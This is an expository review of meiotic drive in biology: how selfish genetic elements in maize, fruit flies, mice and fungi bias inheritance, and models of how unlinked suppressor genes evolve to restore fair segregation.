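Sex ratios normally correct themselves. If males are scarce, a newborn male can expect more mates than a newborn female, so parents disposed to have sons get more grandchildren, and the genes responsible spread until the sexes are about equal. R. A. Fisher made this argument, and Hamilton (1967) noticed that it fails for genes on the Y chromosome. A father never passes his Y to a daughter, so her children don't help it spread. A Y whose sperm always fertilized the egg would give its carrier only sons, all of them carrying that Y.

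Hamilton worked out what would happen if one male in a thousand had such a Y, assuming random mating and two offspring per female. The ratio of driving to ordinary Y chromosomes then doubles every generation, because a carrier has two sons where another male has one. A starting population of 1,000 females falls to about 410 in the tenth generation, 13 in the thirteenth, and fewer than one in the fifteenth. The driver keeps its advantage until every female mates with a carrier, and then the population dies out. The excess of males doesn't slow the driver's spread, because it doesn't reduce the driving Y's advantage over an ordinary one.

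A male with a fully driving X, by contrast, fathers only daughters. The driving X spreads about a third as fast as a driving Y, because drive works only in males and an X chromosome spends only a third of its generations there. At first it helps the population grow, because the number of females limits the number of young and one male can fertilize several females. In Hamilton's example, where each male can mate with two females, some females first fail to find a mate in generation 27.

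Weaker X drive need not end in extinction. Meng and Yamashita (2025), in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, reran Hamilton's model with drivers of different strengths and found that the threshold for extinction was 75% X-bearing sperm. Once a driver of that strength is fixed, there are three females to every male. Each male can mate with two, so two thirds of the females breed. Each breeding female has two offspring, of which three quarters are daughters, so the number of females holds steady (2/3 × 2 × 3/4 = 1). Above 75% the number shrinks, while below 75% it keeps growing even though the driver still goes to fixation. Changing the assumptions about mating and family size raised the threshold but did not remove it.

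### Evidence that drive can end a population

*Polyandry prevents extinction* (2010) reports that a sex-ratio driver can wipe out laboratory populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, and that when females mate with several males, this protects the population.

Simoni, Hammond and colleagues (2020), in *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae*, engineered a driver that sits on an ordinary chromosome in a malaria mosquito. It copies itself onto the partner chromosome, and in males it also cuts up the X during sperm production, so about 93% of their offspring are male. The researchers introduced it into four cages of 600 mosquitoes. The two cages that started with the driver on 25% of chromosomes died out in generations 5 and 6, and the two that started at 2.5% died out in generations 9 and 13. The shortage of females was only part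 of the cause, since the driver also disrupts a gene that females need to develop normally. Because this driver was designed to be hard to resist, the result is weak evidence of how often natural drivers wipe out populations.

The best candidate for a wild population collapse caused by a cheating gene is a population of the mushroom-feeding fly *Drosophila neotestacea* in a Seattle park. Pinzone (2014), in *Multiple Mating and Sex-Ratio Drive in Drosophila neotestacea*, reports that a 2010 collection there contained 175 flies of this species, 91% of them female. About 47% of the X chromosomes carried a driver that kills Y-bearing sperm. A year later, the same collecting effort in the same season yielded 249 fruit flies of all species, but only three *D. neotestacea*. All three were females carrying the driver, and only one had mated.

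That is what a collapse from lack of males should look like, but the evidence comes from only one site and two visits. The driver's frequency alone would predict a population about 74% female, so something else must have raised the figure to 91%. Females may have come to the bait more readily. Pinzone says the crash "may indicate" a local extinction caused by the driver. Simoni and colleagues cite the same case but attribute the crash to the driver without qualification.

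Such drivers have also persisted in other wild populations. According to *Ancient gene drives*, an X driver in *D. pseudoobscura* reaches a frequency of about 30% near the border between the United States and Mexico and becomes rarer towards Canada. This pattern seems to have been stable for at least 80 years, with no sign of suppression.

Pinzone's mating experiments suggest one reason. A fully driving X goes to all of a male's offspring instead of half, so it can spread if carriers father more than half as many young as other males, which is the invasion condition with δ = 1. After a single mating, carriers of the *D. neotestacea* driver produced 64% as many offspring as other males, enough for the driver to spread. But they ran out of sperm sooner, and Pinzone estimated that their relative output fell below half after two or three matings in about a day. Among five populations, the driver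 was rarest where females mated most often, and its frequency ranged from 6% in Edmonton to 50% in Portland. Five populations are a small sample, though, and mating habits may vary along with something else that affects the driver, such as climate.

Movement between populations may also matter. Hamilton expected that where animals mate mostly with their neighbours, a driving Y would make the local population collapse and ordinary immigrants would then repopulate the area. The Seattle park is surrounded by city, and Pinzone suggests that a lack of immigrants contributed to the crash there.

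Hamilton also thought biologists had found so little Y drive because it spreads so fast that species prone to it would die out before anyone could study them. In 1967 he knew of one probable case, in the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, and Simoni and colleagues add a second, in the mosquito *Culex pipiens*.

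## How drivers get into more than half the gametes

An allele can raise its share of an organism's working gametes by getting into more of them or by disabling the rest. In female meiosis, an allele that steers its chromosome towards the one cell that becomes an egg gains copies without reducing the number of eggs the mother makes. In males and many fungi, meiosis has no such favoured cell, and the known drivers disable gametes that lack them.

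A driver that kills the gametes lacking it raises its share of the gametes without making more copies of itself. If a heterozygote makes 100 spores and the driver destroys the 50 that lack it, all the survivors carry the driver, but there are still only 50 copies of it. If every dead spore means one fewer offspring, c is 1/2 and δ is 1, so the break-even figure (1 − c)(1 + δ) is 1 and a rare driver gains nothing. It spreads when rare only if the surviving gametes produce some of the offspring that the dead ones would have, as a male's spare sperm often do.

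### Maize: pulling a chromosome towards the egg

Some maize plants carry a version of chromosome 10 called abnormal chromosome 10, or Ab10. When a plant with one Ab10 and one ordinary chromosome 10 is the mother, about 70% to 83% of its offspring inherit Ab10, according to Presgraves and colleagues. The bias does not arise when the plant is the father.

Ab10 carries several knobs, which are dense blocks of one short DNA sequence repeated many times. Knobs are common on other maize chromosomes too, and in most plants they have no effect on which strand reaches the egg. Ab10 also has genes for two kinesins, motor proteins that move along the fibres that pull chromosomes apart. *Mechanisms, Machinery, and Dynamics of Chromosome Segregation in Zea mays* describes how these proteins attach to the knobs. KINDR acts on knobs made of a repeat about 180 DNA letters long, and TRKIN acts on knobs made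 of a repeat about 350 letters long.

Drive also depends on the layout of the cells. *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive* explains that the two divisions in a maize ovule leave four cells in a row, and only the bottom one gives rise to an egg. Before the first division, a crossover between the centromere and the knobs leaves each chromosome of the pair with one knobbed strand and one without knobs. The first division sends these two chromosomes to different cells. In the second, the kinesins pull the knobbed strands ahead of the centromeres, towards the outer ends of the row, so one of them lands in the bottom cell.

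Without that crossover, the bottom cell receives Ab10 half the time, as *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize* points out. If a fraction x of meioses have the right crossover and the pull never fails, Ab10 gets into

x + (1 − x)/2 = (1 + x)/2

of the eggs, so x is the driver's strength, δ. When crossovers shuffle the four strands thoroughly, x is 2/3, because two of the three strands that could share a cell with a given knobbed strand are plain. That gives 83%, the top of the measured range.

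The kinesins also act on knobs elsewhere in the genome, so in a plant with Ab10, other chromosomes with knobs get into more than half of the eggs too. *The maize abnormal chromosome 10 meiotic drive haplotype* (Dawe 2022) credits Ab10 with enlarging the maize genome by promoting knobs throughout it. Genes close to a knob on another chromosome can therefore gain from the distortion, so the cabal extends beyond chromosome 10.

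Plants with two copies of Ab10 produce fewer seeds and less viable pollen. The Ab10 region spans about 100 million DNA letters and includes hundreds of genes the plant needs for normal growth. Brady and Dawe (2025), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the distributions of three chromosomal drive haplotypes*, searched DNA data from more than 10,000 samples of maize and its wild relatives for Ab10 and two other driving chromosomes. They found Ab10 in 6.32% of plants from traditional varieties, but fewer than about 0.5% of modern inbred lines carried any of the three. Inbreeding leaves a plant with two matching copies of nearly all its DNA, so the drivers should be rare in inbred lines if they mainly harm plants with two copies.

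### Fruit flies: disabling sperm that carry a target

Biologists have known since 1959 about *Segregation Distorter* (SD), a version of chromosome 2 in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. A male with one SD chromosome and one ordinary chromosome 2 passes SD to 95% to 100% of his offspring (Herbette, Wei and colleagues, 2021, *Distinct spermiogenic phenotypes underlie sperm elimination in the Segregation Distorter meiotic drive*).

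The distortion depends mainly on two loci. The driver, *Sd*, is an incomplete extra copy of the gene *RanGAP*, and the cell makes a shortened protein from it. The target, *Responder*, is a sequence of about 120 DNA letters repeated many times near the centromere. Chromosomes with more repeats are more vulnerable. According to Herbette and colleagues, chromosomes with more than 2,000 repeats rarely reach the offspring of SD males, while those with fewer than about 200 are immune. SD chromosomes have fewer than 20, so *Sd* does not harm the sperm that carry it.

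There are four possible combinations of the two loci.

| Driver locus | Responder repeats | What happens to the sperm in an SD male |
|---|---|---|
| *Sd* | Few | They survive, and their rivals fail |
| *Sd* | Many | They fail because of their own driver |
| Ordinary | Many | They fail |
| Ordinary | Few | They survive |

Geneticists call the second row a "suicide" combination, and it is the reason the two loci have to be linked. Suppose a male has *Sd* and few repeats on one chromosome, and the ordinary allele and many repeats on the other. If every sperm with many repeats fails, half of his sperm survive. A fraction 1 − r of the survivors carry *Sd*, where r is the recombination fraction between the loci. That fraction is 99% when r is 0.01 and 90% when r is 0.1.

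When r is 1/2, the driver gets into only 50% of the surviving gametes. An unlinked *Sd* would destroy half of the male's sperm without increasing its own share, while the short, insensitive version of *Responder* got into all the survivors. Eventually there would be few sensitive chromosomes left to kill. A two-part driver whose parts assort independently therefore can't invade a population, a restriction that Presgraves and colleagues call a "linkage sieve". Males of this fruit fly species make no crossovers, so the shuffling happens a generation earlier than in the example. Crossovers in the mother separate the two parts, and the effects appear in her sons.

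*Sd* and *Responder* lie on either side of the centromere, where crossovers are rare. Most SD chromosomes also carry inversions, stretches of DNA flipped end to end. When an inverted chromosome pairs with an ordinary one, crossovers within the flipped stretch rarely produce viable offspring, so the genes in it stay together.

Navarro-Dominguez, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Epistatic selection on a selfish Segregation Distorter supergene*, tested which parts of one African SD chromosome are needed for drive. The chromosome carries two overlapping inversions that cover about 40% of its right arm. After correction for differences in survival, chromosomes that kept both *Sd* and the inversions went to between 96% and 98% of offspring. Those that kept *Sd* but lost the inversions went to 51%, close to the 50% expected without drive. So in this version of the driver, *Sd* also needs a component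 in the inversions or the DNA just beside them.

The team also examined 204 chromosomes from a population in Zambia. Three had both *Sd* and the inversions, three had *Sd* alone, and none had the inversions alone. Crossovers occur quite readily between the two, and the team calculated that they should halve the association in about 28 generations, or less than three years. The association persists, which is strong evidence that selection keeps favouring chromosomes with both.

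SD chromosomes make up less than 5% of the copies of chromosome 2 in wild populations. Most of the African ones kill flies that inherit two, and SD also harms males that carry one. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which SD males left an average of 104 offspring each, while SD males with an allele that stops the killing left 225. With fair inheritance, about 112 of those 225 offspring would carry the SD chromosome, slightly more than the maximum of 104 with killing. In that test, killing raised SD's share without raising its number of copies. But each male had two females and 12 days to mate, and a male that mates less often would probably lose fewer offspring.

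### What happens inside the failing sperm

Nobody yet knows how *Sd* and *Responder* combine to ruin a sperm. The normal RanGAP protein works outside the cell nucleus, where it helps keep molecules moving in and out. The shortened version still works as an enzyme but ends up inside the nucleus. *A Protamine Knockdown Mimics the Function of Sd in Drosophila melanogaster* (Gingell and McLean, 2020) describes how this disrupts protein import. The damage becomes visible much later, when a developing sperm replaces the proteins that normally package its DNA with protamines, which pack it far more tightly.

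Herbette and colleagues compared two kinds of SD male, both of which passed SD to nearly all their offspring. In one, where the rival chromosome had a very high number of repeats, about half of the developing sperm took up too little protamine and died before maturing. In the other, many of the sperm with the rival chromosome took up protamine almost normally and reached the organ where the male stores sperm, but fathered hardly any young. The team proposes that a quality check in the cell destroys badly packed sperm, and that only chromosomes with a very large number of repeats trigger it.

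The most recent study adds a second source of variation, in the SD chromosome itself. Cells copy *Responder* DNA into small RNA molecules, and similar RNAs help to control the packing of DNA elsewhere. In *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the *Responder* RNAs in the testes of males with either of two SD chromosomes. In males with the SD-Mad chromosome, these RNAs were at about half their normal level. When the team deleted *Sd* from that chromosome, the level recovered and transmission fell to 54%. When they inserted a few extra *Responder* repeats at a site on the rival chromosome that makes a lot of small RNA, *Responder* RNA levels rose and SD-Mad's advantage shrank.

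The second chromosome, SD-5, is just as strong a driver, but with it the small RNAs were not depleted, and raising their level in the same way made no difference. Removing a gene called *Kipferl* is a less specific intervention that raises the output of RNA from *Responder* and from unrelated repeats. It cut SD-Mad's transmission from about 97.5% to 81.5% and SD-5's from almost 100% to 94%.

Edvalson and colleagues suggest that long blocks of *Responder* need these RNAs to be packed properly and that SD-Mad reduces their supply, so a chromosome with almost no repeats would be unaffected. The experiments support a role for the RNAs in one version of SD, but they don't establish how a misplaced RanGAP protein would reduce them, and they provide little evidence about how SD-5 works.

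### House mice: a poison for all sperm and an antidote for some

The t-haplotype of house mice is a large block of linked alleles on chromosome 17. A heterozygous male passes it to at least 90% of his offspring because it impairs the swimming of the sperm that don't carry it.

Developing sperm stay connected by bridges of cytoplasm, the fluid inside cells, so a gene's product can leak from one sperm into its neighbours. At least four driving loci on the t-haplotype are active early, before meiosis has separated the chromosomes, and Presgraves and colleagues suggest that this timing lets their products affect every sperm, whichever chromosome it later carries. These products disturb SMOK, an enzyme that controls the beating of the sperm's tail. Sperm with the t-haplotype later make an altered version of SMOK that doesn't spread through the bridges, so it helps only them.

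The rescue is only partial. *A meiotic driver alters sperm form and function in house mice* (Winkler and Lindholm, 2022) presents evidence against the usual view that sperm with the t-haplotype escape unharmed. Damage to sperm with and without the t-haplotype would be consistent with carrier males doing poorly when a female mates with several partners.

Some versions of the t-haplotype kill embryos that inherit two copies, and others make males with two copies sterile. When two carriers of the same lethal version mate, the father passes it to at least 90% of the embryos and the mother to half, so 45% to 50% of them inherit two copies and die.

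If the death of homozygotes were the t-haplotype's only disadvantage, and carrier males passed it on 90% of the time, two thirds of adult mice would be carriers once the population had settled. The actual figure ranges from 0% to about 30%. The difference suggests that its other disadvantages, including poor performance in sperm competition, matter a great deal.

### Fungi: one gene that makes both parts

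*Podospora* is a genus of fungi that package the products of meiosis in sacs, usually with four spores in each. Some strains carry a gene called *Spok*. When a strain with a particular *Spok* gene mates with one that lacks it, the gene produces a toxin that spreads to all the developing spores and an antidote that stays in the spores carrying the gene. The other spores die, leaving two in the sac instead of four. If the killing is complete, every surviving spore from such a mating carries the driver.

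The killing destroys half of the spores in those sacs, and losing a spore matters more than losing a sperm. If a spore's chance of founding a new fungus did not depend on whether its neighbours died, a rare *Spok* gene would neither gain nor lose copies by killing, as in the example of the 100 spores. But the rival allele loses all of its copies in a sac where the killing happens. When *Spok* is rare, few copies of the rival are in such sacs, so the rival loses little. Once *Spok* is common, most of them are, and *Spok* spreads quickly. The gene therefore needs luck, or some benefit to the surviving spores, to start spreading.

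At least some *Spok* genes did spread. *Spok1* is at high frequency in *Podospora comata*, and *Spok2* probably reached fixation in *Podospora anserina* before some strains lost it. Fixation removes a driver's harm as well as its advantage, because every spore then has the antidote and the toxin kills none of them.

*Spok3* and *Spok4* sit inside a transposon, a stretch of DNA that can move to new places in the genome, and researchers have found that transposon in at least four locations. This gives the two genes another way to persist, because a driver that has reached fixation at one site could in principle move to another and begin to drive again. Different strains of *P. anserina* carry different sets of *Spok* genes, and Presgraves and colleagues report that crosses between strains with different sets always kill some spores.

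### Why the parts have to stay together

All three killers make something harmful that reaches gametes whether or not they carry the driver, but the protection stays with the driver. *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives* (Madgwick and Wolf, 2021) distinguishes two versions. Poison-antidote systems, such as *Spok* and the t-haplotype, harm gametes that lack the antidote. Killer-target systems, such as SD, harm gametes that carry a target, and the driver is protected because it comes without that target.

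Ab10 is similarly split into two parts, kinesin genes and knobs, though it doesn't poison anything. Its kinesins can act on any knob in the cell, and only strands with knobs benefit. A chromosome with the kinesin genes but no knobs would help its knobbed partner into the egg.

Killer drivers have the same problem. A mutant allele that makes the poison without the antidote destroys its own gametes. A mutant that makes only the antidote is a greater threat to the driver, because it survives the poison without the fitness loss from producing it. Madgwick and Wolf show that if making the antidote doesn't reduce fitness, this mutant always does better than the ordinary allele and can displace the driver.

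A driver therefore lasts longer if crossovers can't separate its parts. *Spok* encodes both parts in one gene, as do the *wtf* genes of fission yeast. In Ab10, SD and the t-haplotype, inversions (five in the t-haplotype) hold the parts together. The X and Y chromosomes hardly exchange DNA. This may be one reason why researchers have identified more than 20 independent drivers on the sex chromosomes of *Drosophila*, such as the one behind the Winters sex-ratio system in *D. simulans*, but only one on the other chromosomes. Drivers on the sex chromosomes are also easier to notice.

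These cases fit Haig and Grafen's argument that crossing over breaks up cabals, because most surviving cabals are in places where crossing over is rare. Ab10 does need crossovers between the centromere and the knobs, but not among its own parts.

Low recombination lets harmful mutations build up over time, because selection can't easily remove a mutation from an inversion without removing the driver as well. Presgraves and colleagues report that SD, the t-haplotype and other large drivers have accumulated extra harmful mutations and repetitive DNA. Some of the damage in homozygotes, which helps keep these drivers from fixation, is therefore a by-product of the linkage that lets them drive. It is unclear how much, because harm from the distortion is hard to separate from harm from nearby mutations.

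These drivers have lasted a long time despite that burden. Madgwick and Wolf cite estimates that SD is more than a million years old and the t-haplotype more than two million. Individual versions can be replaced much faster. In some fruit fly populations, one SD chromosome has replaced another in less than 30 years while the overall frequency of SD barely changed.

### How common drive is

Presgraves and colleagues write that biologists have found drive in virtually every major group of organisms with complex cells studied closely in the laboratory, including plants, fungi, insects, fish and mammals. They expect to find much more, though they call their view of its importance a "hunch" and give no estimate of the share of species or genes affected.

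The broadest figure in their review is that at least 15% or so of species with complex cells have B chromosomes, extra chromosomes that an organism can do without. B chromosomes persist through various kinds of biased transmission. Many of these biases arise before or after meiosis, so whether the figure belongs in an estimate of meiotic drive depends on how broadly one defines the term. In the maize survey by Brady and Dawe, 12.28% of plants from traditional varieties had at least one B chromosome, about twice the share that had Ab10.

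Weak drivers could be the largest undetected group. The maize survey also found K10L2, a smaller relative of Ab10, in 5.16% of the plants. K10L2 gets into only 51% to 52% of the eggs when paired with an ordinary chromosome. A researcher would need to score almost 20,000 offspring from a single cross to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 51% share from an even one at the usual 5% significance threshold.

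Because crosses miss so many drivers, Presgraves and colleagues propose searching genomes for the traces that drivers leave, such as genes active in the testes that have multiplied rapidly on a sex chromosome. The one clear success is a fruit fly gene called *Stellate*. In 1992 the biologist Laurence Hurst predicted from such traces that it was the remains of a driver, and two studies in 2025, one of them by Meng and Yamashita, confirmed that it can bias the sex ratio. More recent scans have produced many candidates, but few have been tested in crosses. A driver can also leave the same traces as an ordinary useful gene, so the number of candidates doesn't reliably show how many drivers there are.

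Sources disagree about whether humans have meiotic drivers. *What can we learn from selfish loci that break Mendel's law?* (Zanders, 2022) includes humans among the species with drivers, while *Meiotic drive in house mice* (Arora and Dumont, 2022) describes human cases as elusive. Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as a driver. Presgraves and colleagues note that when two human chromosomes have fused at their centromeres, the fused chromosome gets into the egg more often than its unfused counterparts. This is a real bias in female meiosis, but it involves a rare rearrangement of whole chromosomes. Nobody has yet confirmed a human equivalent of SD or the t-haplotype.

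## Why the rest of the genome suppresses drivers

A harmful driver makes almost every other gene in its carriers leave fewer copies, so an allele elsewhere in the genome can spread by stopping the driver. Leigh used this idea in *Adaptation and Diversity* (1971) to explain why inheritance is mostly fair even though an allele can gain so much by cheating. Later biologists calculated that such a suppressor gains surprisingly little when drive is weak.

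### Leigh's argument

Leigh reasoned that drivers harm the organisms that carry them, and that genes unlinked to a driver share this harm but not the driver's advantage in transmission. Unlinked genes make up most of the genome, so mutations that suppress the driver should eventually appear among them, and selection should make those mutations common.

The best-known drivers harm their carriers, but a driver doesn't have to be harmful. Unlinked genes gain nothing by stopping a harmless driver, so it would spread to fixation unopposed. The argument therefore explains why genomes resist harmful drivers, but not why they would resist unfairness as such.

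Under independent assortment, unlinked genes get into half of the working gametes with or without the driver, so they gain nothing to offset the offspring lost because of it. Most genes are unlinked to any given driver. In a species with 23 chromosome pairs of equal size, 22 of every 23 genes are on a different chromosome from it.

The step from there to an actual suppressor is the least certain. A mutation that can stop the driver must be possible, must do its carriers more good than harm, and must survive the chance losses that eliminate most rare alleles.

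According to *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019), Leigh showed mathematically how selection could favour a suppressor of a sex-ratio distorter. Suppose a driving X chromosome has left three females for every male, so that the average male has three times as many young as the average female. If a daughter counts as 1, a son counts as 3. Three quarters of the offspring of a male with the driver are daughters, so he averages 1.5 per offspring. A male whose suppressor restores an even split averages 2, so he can expect a third more grandchildren. A suppressor on an ordinary chromosome gets the full benefit because it goes to half of his sons and half of his daughters.

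In 1977 Leigh called the genes that gain from a distortion a "cabal" and the rest of the genome the "commonwealth". Ten years later he wrote that the great majority of genes would unite against any gene that pursued its own advantage "at the expense of the common interest of the whole".

### Why it matters where the suppressor is

Other mathematical work seemed to show that fair meiosis should not last. In *Modifier theory of meiotic drive*, Liberman (1976) studied modifiers, alleles that change how the alleles at another locus divide among the gametes. He concluded that a mixture of two alleles under Mendelian inheritance is unstable for every recombination fraction between 0 and 1/2.

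Suppose alleles A and a persist together at one locus, and a mutation close by on the same chromosome raises A's share of the gametes. Copies of the mutation tend to sit on chromosomes that carry A, so they get into extra gametes too. A mutation that raises a's share gains in the same way by travelling with a. Genes close to the locus can therefore gain by biasing meiosis toward either allele.

The mathematical biologist Ilan Eshel found in 1985 that modifiers unlinked to the locus they affect always become more common if they bring the split between A and a closer to even, and decline if they move it further from even. As Úbeda and Haig (2005) explain in *On the Evolutionary Stability of Mendelian Segregation*, an unlinked modifier that favours A is no more likely to travel with A than with a. It shares the losses of a as much as the gains of A, so only its effect on the organism's fitness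 determines whether it spreads. The geneticist James Crow, in *Why is Mendelian segregation so exact?* (1991), thought this mechanism was "mainly responsible for keeping the Mendelian system honest".

*A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans* excludes regions without free recombination from this reasoning, citing SD and the t-haplotype, where inversions hold the parts of the driver together. That exclusion seems too broad. Genes trapped inside an inversion benefit from drive along with the driver, but a gene on another chromosome is still unlinked to the whole inverted block, so Eshel's argument applies to it.

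### What an unlinked suppressor gains

Veller quantified this with a model that starts with a driver D at its stable frequency of δ/s, where s is the fraction of fitness that DD organisms lose. If δ is 0.05 and s is 0.1, that frequency is one half, and half of all organisms are Dd. A mutation then produces one copy of a suppressor, M, whose only effect is to restore a fair draw in Dd heterozygotes.

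Suppose M is on a different chromosome. It can't increase its own share of the gametes, but it can change how often D accompanies it. In a Dd organism that carries M, half of the gametes with M also carry D. Without suppression, 52.5% of them would. The difference matters because an offspring that inherits D has an even chance of inheriting a second D from its other parent and losing a tenth of its fitness, which is an average loss of 5%. The gain to M from one generation of suppression is therefore

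½ × 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.000625

where ½ is the proportion of organisms that are Dd.

Some of the benefit carries over into later generations. The copies of M that an organism passes on are slightly less likely than average to be in the company of D, and independent assortment only halves that difference each generation. The contributions add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2, so the full advantage is about 0.00125, or an eighth of one percent. With p for the driver's frequency, Veller's general formula is

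2p²(1 − p)δs

This small advantage gives each new suppressor only about a one in 400 chance of escaping early loss, since Haldane's rule of thumb puts that chance at twice the advantage. That is still 50 times the chance of a mutation with no effect in a population of 10,000, the size Veller simulated. Suppressors that survive take about 550 generations to double in frequency, much longer than the 14 or so the driver took while it was rare.

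Selection for suppressors is much stronger when the driver is strong. Suppose a driver gets into all of the gametes of one sex (δ = 0.5 averaged over both sexes) and having two copies is lethal. It too would settle at a frequency of one half, but the formula gives an unlinked suppressor an advantage of 12.5%, enough to double its frequency about every six generations. That figure is only rough, because the formula assumes weak drive and weak selection.

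Veller's model also assumes that the suppressor has no direct effect on fitness, which leaves out a benefit that Úbeda and Haig mention. Drive in males usually reduces the number of working sperm, so an unlinked allele that suppresses drive may spread simply because its carriers are more fertile, particularly where females mate with several males.

### A few close genes against many distant ones

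A suppressor M close to the driver can gain more, but only if it arises on a chromosome carrying the ordinary allele d, which it then protects from being shut out of gametes. In the example, an unprotected copy of d leaves 0.95 copies when it is paired with D and 1 when it is paired with another d, or 0.975 on average. A protected copy always leaves 1, an advantage of about 2.5%. If M instead arises right beside D, it suppresses the drive of its own chromosome, which then carries D's cost without its advantage and almost certainly disappears.

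The table compares suppressors at different distances for the same driver (δ = 0.05, s = 0.1). The figures are Veller's approximations.

| Where the suppressor arises | Its advantage | Its chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Right beside D | None | About 0 |
| Right beside d | 2.5% | 5% |
| On the same chromosome, with a recombination fraction of 0.1 | 0.6% | 1.25% |
| On another chromosome | 0.125% | 0.25% |

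Half of the mutations right next to the driver's locus arise beside D and half beside d, so their average chance of survival is 2.5%, ten times that of a mutation on another chromosome. Veller found that, in general, an unlinked suppressor's chance of survival is about 2δ times that of a tightly linked one, whatever the cost s.

This result goes against reasoning from interests. It arises because a suppressor locked to d stays separate from D permanently, however weak the drive is. An unlinked suppressor is separated from D only to the extent that drive would otherwise have brought them together, so its advantage has an extra factor of δ and catches up as drive gets stronger.

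Each unlinked locus is usually a poorer source of suppressors than a closely linked one, but there are many more unlinked loci. Veller compared the totals for a species with n chromosomes of equal size (counting one from each pair) and no crossing over, so that every gene on the driver's chromosome is as good as next door to it. If suppressor mutations are equally likely everywhere, each of the other n − 1 chromosomes supplies 2δ times as many successful suppressors as the driver's own. They supply the majority between them if 2δ(n − 1) is more than 1, which means that

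n > 1 + 1/(2δ)

For δ = 0.05, the species needs more than 11 chromosomes. For δ = 0.9, the threshold is about 1.6, so two are enough, but a driver that strong would have to work in both sexes. A driver that takes all the gametes of only one sex has a δ of 0.5. The threshold is then exactly 2, so the species needs at least three chromosomes.

In a simplified human genome with 23 equal chromosomes, unlinked genes would be the main source of suppressors for any driver that got into more than about 51.1% of gametes, averaged over the sexes. Crossing over would lower that threshold because it weakens the linkage between a driver and most of the genes on its chromosome. Differences in chromosome size would raise it because they put more pairs of genes on the same chromosome.

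The result changes a great deal if a suppressor also harms its carriers, for instance by using energy or interfering with useful genes. If M reduces its carriers' offspring by 0.1%, the unlinked version's advantage in the example falls from 0.125% to 0.025%, and it loses most of its small chance of surviving. The advantage of the version beside d falls only from 2.5% to 2.4%. If the reduction is 0.2%, the unlinked version can't spread at all. Weak drivers are therefore likely to be suppressed mainly by genes close to them, and Veller writes that in some species the "party" of linked genes will police Mendel's first law more often than the parliament will.

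The assumption that suppressor mutations are equally likely everywhere is also doubtful. A mutation that suppresses a driver by changing the sequence it attacks has to be on the driver's own chromosome pair. But if a driver works by attracting the proteins that attach centromeres to the cell's machinery, the genes for those proteins are probably on another chromosome.

### Distorters that provoke their own suppression

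Veller's suppressor only corrects the draw, so it has little time to act while a driver is spreading to fixation and no effect once the driver is fixed and no heterozygotes remain. Scott and West studied suppressors that can still gain then, because they remove the harm the driver causes.

They study what they call a trait distorter, a gene that pushes some trait of the organism away from its best value and gets into more offspring as a result, such as a driving X that skews the sex ratio. A distorter of strength k gets into a fraction (1 + t)/2 of a heterozygote's offspring, so t corresponds to δ. The distorter also reduces the organism's number of offspring by a fraction c. Both t and c increase with k. The distorter spreads if c is less than t(1 − c), the same condition as for any driver. It then goes to fixation, because one copy does as much harm as two.

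Now a suppressor appears at an unlinked locus. It acts only when the distorter is present, and then reduces its carriers' offspring by a fixed fraction. Organisms without the suppressor leave 1 − c offspring, so the suppressor spreads if that fraction is smaller than c. The distorter then loses its advantage. Only organisms that carry the distorter lose offspring to suppression, so it disappears from the population. If the suppressor is always active instead, the distorter becomes neutral and may persist without any effect.

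In one of Scott and West's examples, t equals k, distortion reduces an organism's offspring by a fraction k/2, and suppression reduces them by 10%. A distorter with a strength of 0.1 reduces offspring by only 5%, so it isn't worth suppressing. But a mutant with a strength of 0.15 can replace it, because its larger share of the offspring outweighs the further reduction in their number, and a still stronger mutant can replace that one. Without suppression, this would continue up to a strength of 1. But once the strength passes 0.2, distortion reduces offspring more than suppression does, and a suppressor can spread. In simulations with 2,000 organisms, distorters and suppressors both grew stronger at first, and then the distorters vanished.

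Selection therefore tends to make distorters strong enough that selection also favors suppressing them, because a stronger version outcompetes a weaker one long before any suppressor appears, even if its strength later leads to its suppression. The argument's weak point is its assumption that one suppressor works equally well against the old and new versions. A mutant that got stronger by evading the suppressor would fare much better in the long run.

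Scott and West also asked how much distortion an organism would suffer on average if new distorters kept appearing. They assume that each new distorter has full effect until its suppressor arrives, and that the distortion is then zero until the next distorter appears. The average is

kθρ_D / ((1 − θ)ρ_S)

Here k is the strength of the distorters, and θ is the cabal's share of the genome (the fraction of loci at which the distortion would be favoured). ρ_D is the probability per generation that a given locus in the cabal produces a new distorter, and ρ_S is the corresponding probability that a given locus outside it produces the suppressor. The size of the genome doesn't matter, because a larger genome produces both distorters and suppressors faster by the same factor.

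They estimate that cabals are small. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the genes that gain from an excess of sons are those on the Y chromosome, and their θ is about 0.001. In women, the genes that gain from an excess of daughters are those on the X chromosomes and outside the nucleus, and their θ is about 0.04. In the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, small mobile pieces of DNA called plasmids can gain if the cell makes more of the substances its neighbours share, and they average about 0.036 of the genes.

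If θ = 0.04, the strength is 0.6 and ρ_D equals ρ_S, the average distortion is 0.6 × 0.04/0.96, or 0.025, which is about 4% of what an unopposed distorter would cause. The average falls to 0.0006 at θ = 0.001 and rises to the full 0.6 at θ = 0.5, the largest value a minority could have.

Average distortion can be low even if each distorter lasts a long time. In one of Scott and West's illustrations, the genome has a million loci, and ρ_D and ρ_S are both one in 100 billion. A cabal with a 4% share would produce a distorter every 2.5 million generations, and each would last about 104,000 generations before its suppressor appeared. These rates are not estimates for any real species. If suppressors were ten times harder to produce than distorters, the average distortion would rise from 0.025 to 0.25. Scott and West expect the most sophisticated distorters to be rare, but they acknowledge that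 suppressors may also be hard to evolve.

They built separate models for a driving X, for plasmids and for a gene that is active only when it comes from the mother, and all three gave the same pattern. They left out drivers such as SD, which gain by killing rival sperm and don't need to change any trait of the organism. They argue that SD would do better if its carriers suffered less harm, so selection across the whole genome favours reducing that harm.

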